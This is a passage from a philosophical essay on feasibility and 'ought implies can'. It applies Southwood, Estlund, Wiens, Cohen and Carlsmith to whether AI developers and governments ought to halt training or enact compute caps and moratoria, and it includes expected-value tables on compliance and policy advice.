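Southwood thinks both reactions to the Pecunians are correct because they involve different senses of "ought". For this argument he stipulates that "feasible" means what agents can bring themselves to do, which requires more than ability. Roughly, someone is *able* to do something if they would probably succeed as long as they tried and did not give up. To *bring themselves* to do it, they must also be capable of deciding to do it because they believe they ought to, of trying once they have decided, and of not giving up. A bystander with a paralysing fear of heights may decide to rescue a colleague from a glass-bottomed bridge and still be incapable of taking the first step. A procrastinator may start refereeing a paper every morning and always abandon it for the crossword.

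Southwood distinguishes four senses of "ought" by the practice each one serves. Each practice has an aim, and a sense of "ought" implies "feasible" only if "ought" claims about the infeasible would be useless for that aim.

| Kind of "ought" | What people use it for | Does it imply "feasible"? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Classifying what is good or desirable | No |
| Prescriptive | Getting others to act by advising or instructing them | No |
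| Deliberative | Determining what one will do by deciding | Yes |
| Hypological | Holding people to account through criticism | No |

Many political theorists had tried to explain the two reactions with the evaluative and prescriptive senses alone, holding that prescriptions to do the infeasible are false, while evaluations of infeasible outcomes can be true. Southwood rejects both halves of this explanation. He adapts Estlund's example of Bill, who is too selfish to stop dumping his rubbish by the road. Believing that he ought to stop may not enable Bill to do so, yet he may stop when the right person tells him to. The prescription would then achieve its aim, even though Bill could not have brought himself to stop. The evaluative sense implies that things would be better if Bill stopped, or that he ought to be less selfish, but not that he acts wrongly by dumping his rubbish.

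The deliberative sense explains why demands on the Pecunians seem unworldly. A claim that people ought to do something cannot help them decide what to do if they cannot bring themselves to do it. The hypological sense, which concerns praise and blame, explains why excusing the Pecunians seems too lenient. We criticise people to hold them accountable, and Southwood thinks criticism can do this even when it has no chance of changing what they do. Bill, for example, can still respond to criticism by compensating his neighbours.

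Suppose that the directors of an AI company believe they ought to stop training but cannot bring themselves to vote for it. "This company ought to stop now" is then false in the deliberative sense, so the board cannot use it to settle what to do. It may be true as a basis for criticising the company, and it may also be true as advice, if the directors would stop when a regulator they respected told them to. If they could bring themselves to stop but would rather not, they have no excuse on this account in any of these senses of "ought". The government can presumably bring itself to seek a cap, so the claim about the government passes the deliberative test too. The claim about a wiser world is naturally read as evaluative, so it does not have to pass that test.

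One worry is that Bill could talk himself out of a duty by reflecting on how selfish he is. A board could do the same by noting that it has never managed to put safety ahead of revenue. Southwood accepts that this reasoning can refute the deliberative claim, but denies that it puts the conduct beyond criticism. He leaves open whether it is ever appropriate to reason this way while deciding, and whether people are accountable only if they could have taken steps earlier to make themselves capable of acting. The answer to the second question would matter a great deal for a company whose past choices made it dependent on constant training.

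The solution depends on "ought" having several senses, which Southwood assumes for the sake of argument. He suggests that the solution's success in explaining the two reactions is some evidence for this assumption, but the evidence is fairly weak because other theories might explain them as well. A director who asks what the company ought to do, full stop, may also feel that the solution doesn't answer her question.

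### What justice demands and what to do overall

Another way to accept both reactions is to say that feasibility limits what states ought to do overall but not what justice demands of them. In *Feasibility as a constraint on 'ought all-things-considered'*, Southwood attributes this view to several philosophers. Joseph Carens argues that states commit an injustice by restricting immigration, but says he is not advising presidents and prime ministers to open their borders. Cohen wrote that when justice is unattainable "we do well to settle for something else".

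Southwood tests the combination with an example. He assumes that states ought overall to do what justice demands unless another consideration outweighs that demand.

1. At first, justice demands that Australia eradicate all social hierarchies, but doing so would destroy the Great Barrier Reef. This cost is high enough that it is not the case that Australia ought to do it overall.
2. Eradicating hierarchies is also infeasible, for the unrelated reason that Australia's institutions are not capable of it.
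3. Circumstances then change so that the reef would survive. Nothing else changes.
4. Nothing now outweighs the demand of justice, so Australia ought overall to eradicate all hierarchies.
5. If states ought overall to do only what is feasible, eradicating hierarchies must have become feasible. Yet the institutions are no more capable than before.

Southwood calls this result "utterly bizarre", because saving a reef should not make a government more competent. He concludes that philosophers must either drop the feasibility limit on what states ought to do overall or accept one on what justice demands, but he does not say which.

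The obvious reply is to change the assumption, so that a demand of justice becomes an overall duty only if it is feasible and nothing outweighs it. Australia would then still have no overall duty at the fourth step. Southwood objects that what a state ought to do overall is supposed to depend on the balance of reasons, and asks why feasibility should be a separate condition when, say, an action's happening on a Friday at 3:29pm is not. Many people who make decisions for a living would answer that they choose the best of the available options, and feasibility determines which options are available. This is a natural way to understand an overall "ought", and it avoids the bizarre result. But it builds the feasibility limit into the meaning of the word, so Southwood thinks it fails to explain why one sense of "ought" has a limit that another lacks.

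He suspects that the combination seems attractive because "justice requires" is ambiguous, as in the earlier example of Australia's processing centres. "Justice requires the US government to secure a cap" could mean only that the world will not be fully just without a cap, and nearly everyone agrees that this can be true even when a cap is infeasible. It could also mean that justice demands this of the government, and people still disagree about whether that can be true when a cap is infeasible.

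A simpler explanation for the conflicting reactions may be that other considerations sometimes outweigh justice. Someone might think that safety calls for a worldwide cap and still oppose it overall because the body enforcing it would have too much power. That objection is to the cap's consequences and would apply just as much if the cap were easy to bring about.

### Idealised and practical restraint

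Political philosophers have debated similar questions using John Rawls's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory works out principles on the assumption that people comply with them, and non-ideal theory drops that assumption. Cozzaglio and Favara (2021), in *Feasibility beyond Non-ideal Theory*, describe two kinds of non-ideal theory. One adapts principles from ideal theory to actual politics. The other, which they associate with Amartya Sen and Wiens, starts from actual circumstances and does without the ideal. Its supporters point out that people can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world.

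In an essay written in a personal capacity, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, applies both ways of thinking to capability restraint, which means holding back AI development to leave more time for making it safe. He first considers an idealised version, in which restraint binds all the relevant developers, people start and stop it rationally, and it has almost no side effects beyond the delay. This assumes more than Rawls does, because it supposes that people decide well as well as comply.

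Even idealised restraint delays whatever benefits safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, which is around 60 million out of 8 billion, and that the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, then on his figures another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A year of safety research that cut that risk from 20 to 18 per cent would easily justify the delay. Carlsmith's best guess is that a world with ideal coordination would restrain AI for several years, especially if it cared about future generations. He does not think it would wait for proof of safety, because the other risks continue in the meantime and the benefit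 of each extra year may shrink.

This is an argument for the claim that "a wiser world would restrain AI", so the refusal of actual governments to cooperate is no objection to it. One could instead object to the numbers, because the background risks might rise during the delay, for example if AI made biological weapons easier to produce.

Carlsmith thinks the harder questions are practical. Countries might cheat, some might never join, and enforcement might concentrate power or give authoritarian regimes an advantage. He accepts that these problems could make every available form of restraint worse than going ahead, even if AI still posed a serious risk. The claim about the government could therefore be false even if the claim about a wiser world is true. An adviser can't simply recommend the policy closest to the ideal, because a weak version of the ideal can do more harm than a very different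 policy.

The idealised case is still useful in practical argument because it distinguishes people who think restraint would be a mistake even under good conditions from people who object only because actual conditions are not good. The second group has a reason to improve those conditions. Carlsmith draws roughly this conclusion when he argues for "building the brakes", meaning giving humanity the option to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears.

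The claim about the company needs separate treatment, because much of the practical difficulty comes from coordinating several countries. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a single developer can hold back. It can use its lead over competitors to spend time on safety, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Neither needs anyone else's agreement. But a lead may give it very little time, and competitors who stay in the race will go on creating the risk. These problems cast doubt on how much good the company would do by stopping, but they don't show that it is unable to stop.

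### Constraints that depend on the purpose

Some political theorists doubt that a single feasibility requirement suits every theory. They think the right requirement depends on what a principle is for and where it is meant to apply. Someone drafting a bill for the current session of Congress should take the present members as given. Someone working out what states owe to people born next century can ignore them, and may not need a feasibility condition at all. On this view, the claim about a wiser world needs very few constraints, while the claim about the company needs strict ones because it includes the word "now". The claim about the government falls between them, and its author should specify the period it covers. This view is sensible but incomplete, because two people with different purposes can each accuse the other of using the wrong constraints, and it provides no way to decide whose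 purpose should prevail.

Political realists object to starting with an ideal at all. They think that conflict over values is a permanent part of politics and that better reasoning would not remove it. Cozzaglio and Favara quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed that a political decision against one side means only "that they have lost", not that they were wrong. On their account, non-ideal theorists who adapt an ideal bring in feasibility too late. These theorists work out their principles first and then use political facts to adjust the results, whereas realists think theorists should study political facts before forming any principles.

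Cozzaglio and Favara propose that a political standard is feasible if it is politically intelligible and people in the relevant context can both recognise it as authoritative and contest it. They consider this test stricter than that of ideal theory but more permissive than that of theorists such as Wiens, and think it leaves room for utopian demands.

A realist would probably be suspicious of the claim about a wiser world if its author thought wisdom would end disagreement about AI. For the claim about the government, the proposal is relevant to how a cap would work. A treaty body whose decisions nobody could challenge would seem to fail the third condition, however well it controlled the world's chips. The proposal is less useful for the claim about the company, unless a large AI developer counts as a kind of political authority. It also concerns legitimacy more than the chance of success.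 A cap could be intelligible, authoritative and open to challenge and still have no chance of passing the Senate, so critics who call caps infeasible usually mean something other than that they lack legitimacy.

### Groups and long periods

The principle that "ought" implies "can" is most plausible for one person deciding what to do today. It is less plausible when the agent is a large group and the action takes years, as in most proposals for AI governance.

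For groups, Southwood suggests a condition modelled on one of Estlund's. A group can feasibly meet a standard only if its members can bring themselves to do whatever the group needs from each of them. How demanding this is depends on whether any member is indispensable. A board that decides by majority can stop a company's training even if two of its nine directors could never vote to stop. But a worldwide halt may need every frontier developer, and if one could not bring itself to stop, the halt would be infeasible for all of them. If "ought" implies "feasible", the developers would then have no collective duty to halt, even though all but one could do their part. It seems odd that one developer's incapacity could cancel a duty of the whole group, and this is a reason to doubt that the principle carries over from individuals to groups.

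A defender can reply that the other developers still have duties, such as pressuring the holdout or supporting a law that would bind it. This seems right, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one test can apply to the group's recommendation as a whole.

Over long periods, a different problem arises because abilities change. If "can" means "can now", the principle would cancel duties that people can't yet fulfil but could easily become able to. Pablo Gilabert argues that people can have "dynamic duties" to expand what is feasible for them. If "can" instead covers anything people might eventually make possible, the principle rules out very little, which is much the same problem Guillery raised for Wiens. Political will changes too. Carlsmith thinks people rely too heavily on the present political climate when they dismiss international restraint, and he mentions the 60 to 80 million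 personnel the Allies mobilised in the Second World War. That example shows how much states can do in an emergency, but not whether they would see AI as an emergency in time.

A ten-year cap would also depend on officials who have not been elected yet. It makes little sense to ask whether the present US government can bring itself to keep the cap in its ninth year, since a different government will have to do that. One could instead divide the recommendation into steps and ask who would take each one and when. "The US government ought to seek a cap" might then mean that this administration ought to open talks and pay for research on verification, and that a later one ought to ratify an agreement if the talks succeed. The present administration could begin its part this year, regardless of what its successors can do.

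## Whether developers' refusal makes a limit infeasible

Many forecasts that a cap or a moratorium would fail are about how AI developers would respond. Developers might train models in secret, move to a country without the limit, or exploit every gap in its wording. Someone who believes such a forecast could conclude that developers have no duty to comply, or that the legislature should not enact the limit. These conclusions need separate arguments, though people often treat them as one. A forecast of disobedience does little to show that disobedience is permissible, but it can be a very good reason for a legislature to enact something else.

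### "Won't", "can't" and "can't bring myself to"

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, answers the objection that a theory of justice is false if it asks more of people than human nature allows. He grants that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. But he, like Southwood, holds that people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. A developer is able to halt its own training runs in this sense, so predicting that it won't halt them doesn't remove any duty it has to do so. It is not able to halt everyone else's, so by Estlund's argument it has no duty to succeed at that.

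People who cannot bring themselves to act are a harder case. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill, the man who dumps his rubbish by the road, to claim that his selfishness exempts him. Estlund then imagines everyone else alive queuing behind Bill, each just as selfish. They all ask to be exempt on the same grounds, so if selfishness doesn't exempt Bill, it doesn't exempt anyone, even if it is part of human nature.

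The queue could equally consist of AI companies. If one company's unwillingness to stop does not remove its duty to stop, the same is true of every other company in the queue, even if the whole industry is unwilling. A competitor's refusal may matter in another way, by reducing the good that a company would do by stopping. But that argument depends on the company's circumstances rather than its own reluctance.

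Some reluctance is justified. Plato's theory of justice required parents to hand over their infants for the community to raise, and many parents could not bring themselves to do it. Estlund argues that if they are right to refuse, it is because love for one's child is a reasonable concern, and they would be right even if few people felt it. A feeling can't justify refusal just by being natural or common, because then a natural tendency to cruelty would make cruelty permissible. A company that refuses a limit therefore has to show that its reasons are good.

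People who act wrongly may still have an excuse, such as a fear of heights that keeps a bystander from crossing a glass bridge to save a life. Estlund would not automatically excuse a bystander who could cross the same bridge to save a cat or someone of their own race. He also doubts the excuse of a doctor who cannot bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen more patients, but would do so for slightly more pay. Directors who said they could not bring themselves to halt training for safety would resemble that doctor if they would readily halt it for two months to install better chips.

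### People who try and fail

Southwood's example of Pecunia challenges this view. Its middle class cannot bring themselves to work as hard for less money, and he thinks this inability cancels one kind of "ought". Southwood's *The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015) also argues that Estlund's objection to limits based on human nature fails but gives him the resources for a different one.

A company's refusal to stop training does not show that it resembles Pecunia. Its directors would resemble the Pecunians if they agreed that they ought to stop but could never pass the motion, or if they gave the order but could not keep from reversing it within a week. A company that refuses because it would rather continue has not shown either inability. Estlund, crediting the philosopher Thomas Nagel, mentions the temptation to say that people who won't work hard without extra pay are simply unwilling, not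 incapable.

A finance minister preparing Pecunia's budget has to treat the attitude of the middle class as a fact about her country, like the size of the harvest, but the middle class can't treat it that way because the attitude is their own.

Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, argues that a lack of motivation sometimes cancels a duty. He accepts Estlund's account of ability for the sake of argument and asks what it means to "try and not give up". He concludes that people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed after repeated attempts in good faith. The phrase can't mean completing all the steps, because then a person who can't do a backflip might count as able to perform a dive that includes one. It also can't mean repeatedly starting, because Bill might set out for the bin every week, decide halfway that he can't be bothered, and still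 be able to get there.

Wiens compares two people who want to write a book. Danny produces a few pages, finds it harder than he expected, and loses interest within a week. Claudia writes well and works on her book for a year before despair and lack of confidence stop her. She starts several more books, and the same thing happens each time. Wiens thinks that Danny may well be able to write a book and that Claudia can't, even though she lacks only motivation. If people ought to do only what they can, she has no duty to write one.

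Wiens's political example is closer to the position of an AI developer. A paranoid dictator would fall if two per cent of the population joined a sustained protest, but nobody knows this. Maggie is typical of the two per cent who are most committed to removing him. She repeatedly resolves to tell her husband or closest friend that she opposes the regime, but each time she falls silent, because either could be an informer and her children could be sent to a labour camp. Wiens concludes that she is unable to join a protest. Because a protest needs people like her, he argues, her society is unable to build a democracy and has no duty to do so. He adds that people can be unable to do something that is psychologically possible, if they are sufficiently unlikely to find the motivation when they sincerely try.

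Like Maggie, a developer may fear the consequences of acting without the others. But Maggie risks her family's lives, and she can't safely find out what anyone else thinks. An AI company can publicly ask its competitors whether they would stop, and it can ask the legislature for a law that binds them all. For its refusal to make a limit infeasible, the company would also need a record of sincere attempts to stop, and a company that has never made one is in Danny's position. Estlund and Wiens disagree about Claudia and Maggie, but neither thinks that people are freed from a duty because they can't be bothered to do it. Wiens attacks the step from "she can't bring herself to do it" to "she can still do it." Estlund's *Reply to Wiens* (2015) defends his view and describes that step as central.

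Wiens also considers what would follow if cruelty turned out to be an incapacity of this kind. He suggests that one could avoid excusing it by adopting the philosopher Peter Graham's proposal that "ought" implies "can" for duties to do things but not for duties to refrain from doing them. A moratorium mostly imposes duties to refrain, so under Graham's proposal a developer that sincerely tried to stop training and kept failing would still have a duty not to train. It might lose only its duties to act, such as preparing its data centres for inspectors.

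### The kidnapper's argument

Pecunia echoes a real argument about British taxes. In 1988 the Conservative government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, set out a defence of the cut that even some egalitarians find hard to resist:

1. Inequalities are justified when they make the worst-off people better off.
2. When the top rate is 40 per cent, talented rich people produce more than they do at 60 per cent, and the worst off benefit as a result.
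3. So the government should not raise the rate back to 60 per cent.

Without disputing either premise, Cohen asked what happens when a rich person presents the argument to a poor one. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) quotes a version from his later book in which highly paid managers tell the badly off that "we shall work less hard" if the tax goes up. An economist who says the managers will work less hard is reporting a fact, but the managers themselves are announcing a choice, which the poor can ask them to justify. According to Crooked Timber, Cohen thought the managers' argument amounted to blackmail.

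His starkest case is a kidnapping:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will return the child only if the parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay him.

A friend of the family could give the parents good advice by making this argument. When the kidnapper makes it, the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows. Cohen accepts that parents are often right to pay. But the kidnapper discredits himself by making the argument, because he himself makes its second premise true, without justification.

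Cohen turned this into a general test for arguments about policy. Many such arguments include a premise about how some group will behave if the policy is in force. A policy has what he calls a comprehensive justification only if that behaviour is justified too. To check this, we imagine any member of society presenting the argument to any other. The argument fails if some speaker could not answer a reasonable demand to justify their own behaviour.

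Now imagine that a developer says this to a committee of legislators:

1. Legislatures should not enact limits that developers will evade.
2. We will evade this moratorium.
3. So you should not enact it.

An independent expert who predicted that the company would evade the moratorium might be giving the committee useful advice, and the company's own statement may be useful too. Cohen notes that a kidnapper who announces his terms can be helping the parents, who may not otherwise know how to get their child back. But the legislators can ask the company why it would evade the law, and unless it has a good answer, it can't use its own evasion to justify having no moratorium. Few companies would say outright that they would evade a law, but a company that says "This limit is unworkable because the industry won't comply" about its own industry is making essentially the same argument, since Cohen's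 test also covers people who only help to make a premise true.

The comparison fits some kinds of refusal better than others. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model would be doing something it had no right to do, just as a kidnapper has no right to keep the child. A company that closed its American offices and moved abroad might be acting within its legal rights, so its critics would have to show that leaving was wrong. A company that lobbied against the moratorium but obeyed it once it became law would not be like the kidnapper at all.

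The comparison also fails when the developer did not help make the premise true. A company can argue that nobody has a reliable way to detect a hidden training run as legitimately as a university engineer can, as long as the company has not obstructed work on detection. The same goes for the claim that the Chinese government will not join.

Sincere belief also matters. Cohen thought talented people would not need special incentives if they were fully committed to the principle that inequalities must help the worst off. Similarly, a developer that says its own industry may cause a catastrophe has more to explain when it refuses a limit than one that has always thought the danger imaginary. Like the kidnapper, who presumably agrees that children should be with their parents, the first developer is acting against a view it professes.

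Cohen's argument also applies to how an agent's options came about. He wrote that the further back one looks at how a feasible set (all the options open to an agent) was formed, the more one finds "open possibilities that were closed by human choice". If a developer had signed contracts that would bankrupt it if it paused, the legislators could ask it to justify signing them.

Cohen's test does not show that the legislature should enact the moratorium. Parents who refuse to pay because the kidnapper's argument is disreputable may never see their child again. Similarly, Cohen says that policies to reduce crime may be justified even though they lack a comprehensive justification, because they would be unnecessary if people behaved as they should.

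### What a developer can say in reply

A developer passes Cohen's test if it can justify its refusal. Three replies seem the most promising.

A company might defend its refusal to pause by citing its directors' duties to shareholders, who include people saving for retirement and who invested on the understanding that the company would try to make money. This defense has some force when activists ask a company to stop voluntarily. It has much less once a moratorium is law, because directors' duties do not generally permit them to break the law for profit, and large fines would make compliance more profitable anyway. Even in the voluntary case, a company's promises to its investors don't settle what it owes the public. If a kidnapper has promised half the ransom to a partner, the parents don't have to accept that promise as a reason for keeping their child. Shareholders' own choices also help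 make a pause costly, so the public can ask them to justify those choices too.

A better reply is that competitors would continue. If one developer stopped and three others carried on, the world might be no safer, and the most careful company might have dropped out. This reply passes Cohen's test because the speaker doesn't decide what the others do. It answers a demand that one company stop alone. A moratorium that binds the whole industry is meant to remove this difficulty, but the reply still works if competitors would evade the moratorium or if foreign developers are outside its reach.

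It also works less well for the companies together than for each one separately. Each of the four can blame the other three, but together they could blame only developers abroad. According to Estlund's principle, if a society's injustice results from individual behaviour that is wrong and inexcusable, the injustice is wrong and inexcusable too. By the same reasoning, an industry can't excuse its failure to stop by pointing to inexcusable refusals by its own members. The principle would not apply if each company had a good excuse, such as having no way to know what the others were doing. The remedy would then be to give them a way to find out.

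The remaining reply is that the developer sincerely disagrees about the risk. Its directors may have studied the evidence and concluded that a moratorium would prevent very little harm and would delay medicines that could save many lives. They can say this to anyone, including the people who are afraid of their models. If they are right, they may have no duty to stop voluntarily, because the duty depended on the danger. This reply distinguishes the developer most clearly from the kidnapper, who doesn't dispute that the child should be at home.

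However, disagreeing about the risk is a reason to oppose a moratorium, not to evade one. Most people accept that they should pay taxes they voted against. A developer that means to disobey needs a further argument, for example that the law is so harmful or unjust that nobody has a duty to obey it. The developer also has a strong financial incentive to believe that the risk is small. Its belief may still be true and sincere, but legislators have reason to want evidence from people with less money at stake.

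These replies are claims about directors' duties to investors, the effects of stopping alone, and the size of the danger. A legislature can assess each of them directly, and none relies on the claim that refusal makes a limit infeasible.

### Professor Procrastinate

A developer might concede all this and still say that promising to stop is pointless because it would break the promise. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a similar case, which Estlund retells. Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept an invitation to review a book and then to write the review. If he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, though only his own habits prevent him. The puzzle is whether he should accept.

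Jackson and Pargetter argue that a professor should not accept an invitation to review a book if he would never write the review. They defend actualism, the view that people ought to do whatever will turn out best given what will actually happen, including their own later failures. Possibilists say that he should accept, because the best course of action he could carry out is to accept and then write the review.

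Each view has an awkward result. Southwood mentions the philosopher Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost a match and will almost certainly smash her opponent in the face if she goes to shake his hand. She concludes that she ought to go away and cool off. It would be strange to tell her to walk over to him because she *could* shake his hand politely, and this counts in favour of actualism. But actualism also seems to let people escape obligations by being unreliable, as when the professor gets out of accepting the review because he never finishes reviews.

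Actualists say that the professor ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept, which sounds like a contradiction. Jackson and Pargetter reply that "he ought to do A and B" does not imply "he ought to do A". Estlund agrees on this point, although he takes no side between actualism and possibilism. He points out that things can be valuable together but not separately. It is good to have steak and steak sauce, but it may not be good to have the sauce if there will be no steak.

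Whether actualists or possibilists are right, the professor has a duty to both accept and write the review. Similarly, a developer has a duty to sign and keep a pledge even if it expects to break it. An actualist might advise it not to sign, and a possibilist might advise it to sign, but both can agree that it ought to sign and keep its word.

The legislature, by contrast, is like the editor looking for a reviewer. An editor who knows the professor's habits should send the book to somebody else. Possibilists can agree, because their view concerns what a person could do through choices under their own control, and the editor doesn't control the professor. In the same way, a legislature has to treat the developers' likely conduct as a fact when it chooses a law. It can consistently believe that developers ought to obey a moratorium and that, because they won't, it should not enact one.

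Estlund draws this conclusion about institutions in general. It can be true that society ought to build an institution and comply with it, even if society ought not to build it because people will not comply. He calls the combined claim an "institutional principle" and a recommendation to build the institution an "institutional proposal". This distinction fits Sirsch's argument in *Beyond "Ought Implies Feasible"* (2021) that the right feasibility requirement depends on the kind of theory, though Sirsch still accepts that "ought" implies "feasible".

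A legislature can be in Professor Procrastinate's position, though, if it would pass a moratorium this year and then fail to fund inspectors next year. An actualist would tell it to expect this failure and choose a law that works without inspectors. A possibilist would tell it to pass the moratorium and fund the inspectors, since it could do both. The dispute makes a practical difference in this case because the obstacle is the legislature's own conduct.

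### How likely compliance has to be

Suppose a legislature must choose between a moratorium on training and an audit regime, which lets developers keep training but has outside experts examine their models. On an invented scale, doing nothing is worth 0, the audit regime 4, and a moratorium that developers obey 10. A moratorium that they evade is worth −2, because honest developers stop while dishonest ones continue in secret.

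If *p* is the chance that developers obey, the expected value of the moratorium is 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which equals 12*p* − 2. This is greater than 4 only if *p* is greater than one half.

| Chance of compliance | Expected value of the moratorium | Value of the audit regime | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 4 | Audit regime |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Equally good |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 4 | Moratorium |
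| 0.9 | 8.8 | 4 | Moratorium |

One developer's likely refusal can determine which policy the legislature should choose. Suppose a moratorium fails if any of four developers evades it. Three are certain to obey, and the fourth has a 0.3 chance of obeying. The moratorium then has a 0.3 chance of success and an expected value of 1.6, so the legislature should choose audits, which are worth 4. The fourth developer would still have had a duty to obey a moratorium. Because it is unlikely to do so, the country gets an outcome worth 4 instead of 10, and the public can hold the company responsible for the difference.

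Even if four developers are each fairly willing to obey a limit, they may not all obey it. If each decides independently, each needs about an 84% chance of obeying for there to be a 50% chance that all four do.

The threshold of one half depends on the invented values. In general, the threshold is (A − E) / (O − E), where A is the value of the alternative, E is the value of an evaded moratorium, and O is the value of an obeyed one. If an evaded moratorium were worth −6, the probability of compliance would have to exceed 0.625. If it did no harm and were worth 0, the probability would only have to exceed 0.4. Two legislators who agree on how likely developers are to comply could therefore disagree about the law because they disagree about how much damage an evaded moratorium would do.

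The legislature also partly controls the chance of compliance, even if a company's motives stay the same. Suppose a company that cares only about profit could earn $500 million by evading the moratorium, and the fine for evasion is $2 billion. If inspectors have a 0.1 chance of catching it, the expected fine is $200 million, so the company evades. If they have a 0.4 chance, the expected fine is $800 million, so it complies.

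Enforcement also imposes burdens. If inspections raised the chance of compliance from 0.3 to 0.7, the moratorium would be worth 6.4 before subtracting the burden of inspections, so it would beat the audit regime only if that burden was below 2.4 on the same scale. Some methods of enforcement would be wrong even if they worked perfectly. Estlund's example is cutting off thieves' hands to end theft. He adds that theft is still wrong when we rightly refuse to stop it that way. Similarly, a legislature might decide not to search every private computer, but developers who escaped detection as a result would still be acting wrongly.

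Legislators also have to estimate *p*, and developers have a reason to make it look low. Suppose the true chance of compliance is 0.6, which would make the moratorium worth 5.2. If developers persuade legislators with warnings that the chance is 0.4, legislators will put the moratorium's value at 2.8 and choose the audit regime, which is worth 4, so the country loses 1.2. Legislators need to estimate the chance that developers will obey an enforced law, and a company's statements while it is still trying to prevent the law are weak evidence of that.

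The example leaves out the possibility that developers might partly obey, which could have some value. Developers that would evade a moratorium might also deceive auditors, in which case 4 is too high for the audit regime. A legislature could also start with audits, learn from them how to detect hidden training runs, and enact a moratorium later with a better chance of compliance.

### When refusal counts against a limit

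One can tell what kind of objection a refusal is by asking whether anything would be wrong with the limit if developers became willing to accept it tomorrow. If so, there is an objection of principle, for example that the limit demands an unreasonable sacrifice or that the danger is too small to justify it. The refusal may have drawn attention to that objection, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A refusal also supports an objection of principle if it shows that developers are unable to comply and "ought" implies "can". On Wiens's view, developers that had repeatedly and sincerely tried to stop and failed would count as unable, while Estlund would deny that such failures cancel the duty.

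Refusal is an empirical obstacle when developers could comply, have no adequate justification for not complying, and are so likely to disobey that another policy would do more good. In the invented example, that means the chance of compliance is below one half. The obstacle may justify the legislature in choosing audits, but it doesn't justify the developers' refusal. It lasts only until better enforcement, or a change in what developers want, raises the chance of compliance above the threshold.

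Developers' refusal does not always count against a limit. They may object loudly to a moratorium that they would probably obey, so it remains the best choice. Someone may be claiming only that developers ought to stop, and their unwillingness does not refute that claim. The limit may also not depend much on their cooperation. If chip manufacturers sold only chips that could not train new models, developers who refused to comply would have nothing to train on once their existing chips wore out.

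## Whether policy advice should exclude unlikely proposals

Before a legislature chooses between a moratorium and an audit regime, civil servants, think tanks and campaign groups have decided which proposals to work out in detail. Many of them drop proposals they think are unlikely to be adopted, and they can do this whether or not they believe that "ought" implies "feasible".

An adviser can use feasibility to filter, discount or redesign proposals. Filtering removes every proposal whose chance of success is below some level. Discounting keeps every proposal but multiplies its value by its chance of success. Redesigning means finding out what makes a proposal unlikely to succeed and changing that part.

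### How the three uses differ

Suppose an adviser is comparing a ten-year compute cap with a law that would only require developers to report large training runs to the government. On an invented scale where doing nothing is worth 0, a cap that works is worth 100 and the reporting law is worth 5. The cap has a 7% chance of success, as in the earlier example where the United States tries to bring it about, and the law has a 60% chance.

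| Proposal | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value | Filter set at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 100 | 7% | 7 | Removes it |
| Reporting law | 5 | 60% | 3 | Keeps it |

The filter removes the proposal with the higher expected value. It would do the same if a working cap were worth 1,000, because it doesn't depend on what a proposal is worth.

The adviser could also recommend both. Suppose campaigning for the cap cuts the law's chance of passing from 60% to 40%, perhaps because supporters have less time for the law or because opponents see it as the first step towards a cap. The law's expected value falls from 3 to 2, but the two proposals together are worth 7 + 2 = 9. If *p* is the cap's chance of passing, pursuing both is worth 100*p* + 2, which is more than the 3 from the law alone as long as *p* is above 1%.

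That 1% is the amount by which the campaign has to raise the cap's chance. If the cap had a 7% chance with or without the campaign, campaigning would achieve nothing and still damage the law. The result therefore depends on who takes the advice. A government that has decided to try for the cap has a 7% chance of getting it. A campaign group with a 10% chance of persuading an otherwise unwilling government to try has only a 0.7% chance, so it should concentrate on the law.

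An adviser can redesign a proposal to improve its chances. The ten-year cap has to survive for ten years, so the adviser might propose a five-year cap instead. On the earlier figures, the five-year cap has about a 9.9% chance if the United States tries. It is better than the ten-year cap only if it is worth more than about 71, so a five-year cap that gave up half the value would be a worse proposal. The 10% filter would exclude the five-year cap too, because its chance is about a tenth of a percentage point too low.

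Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, advises against fixed feasibility thresholds because they hide differences between options on the same side of the line, which people need to know about to choose well. He also objects to lowering the threshold when the stakes are high, because this mixes a proposal's value into what should be a description of its chances. He would rather assess the two separately and then combine them openly.

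Someone who combines them can still reject the option with the highest expected value. In one of his examples, strikers must choose between demanding a 20% raise, which they are very unlikely to get, and a 10% raise, which they are very likely to get. He thinks that severe poverty would be a reason to settle for 10%, while workers in less need could more easily take the risk. Suppose instead that the larger raise has a 45% chance and the smaller an 80% chance. The larger one is then worth more on average, 9% against 8%, but someone who can't pay the rent might sensibly prefer the smaller. The cautious choice is less clear for AI. It is the reporting law if the main fear is a wasted campaign, and the cap if the main fear is an AI catastrophe.

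### When a failed cap does harm

So far, a failed cap has counted as worth 0, but a badly executed cap could be worse than none. In the earlier figures, the United States had a 20% chance of getting an agreement and a 7% chance of a cap that lasted. That leaves a 13% chance of an agreement that fails, either because nobody can verify it or because it collapses early.

| Value of a failed cap | Expected value of the cap | Cap and law together | Law alone |
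|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| −20 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 3 |
| −50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| −60 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

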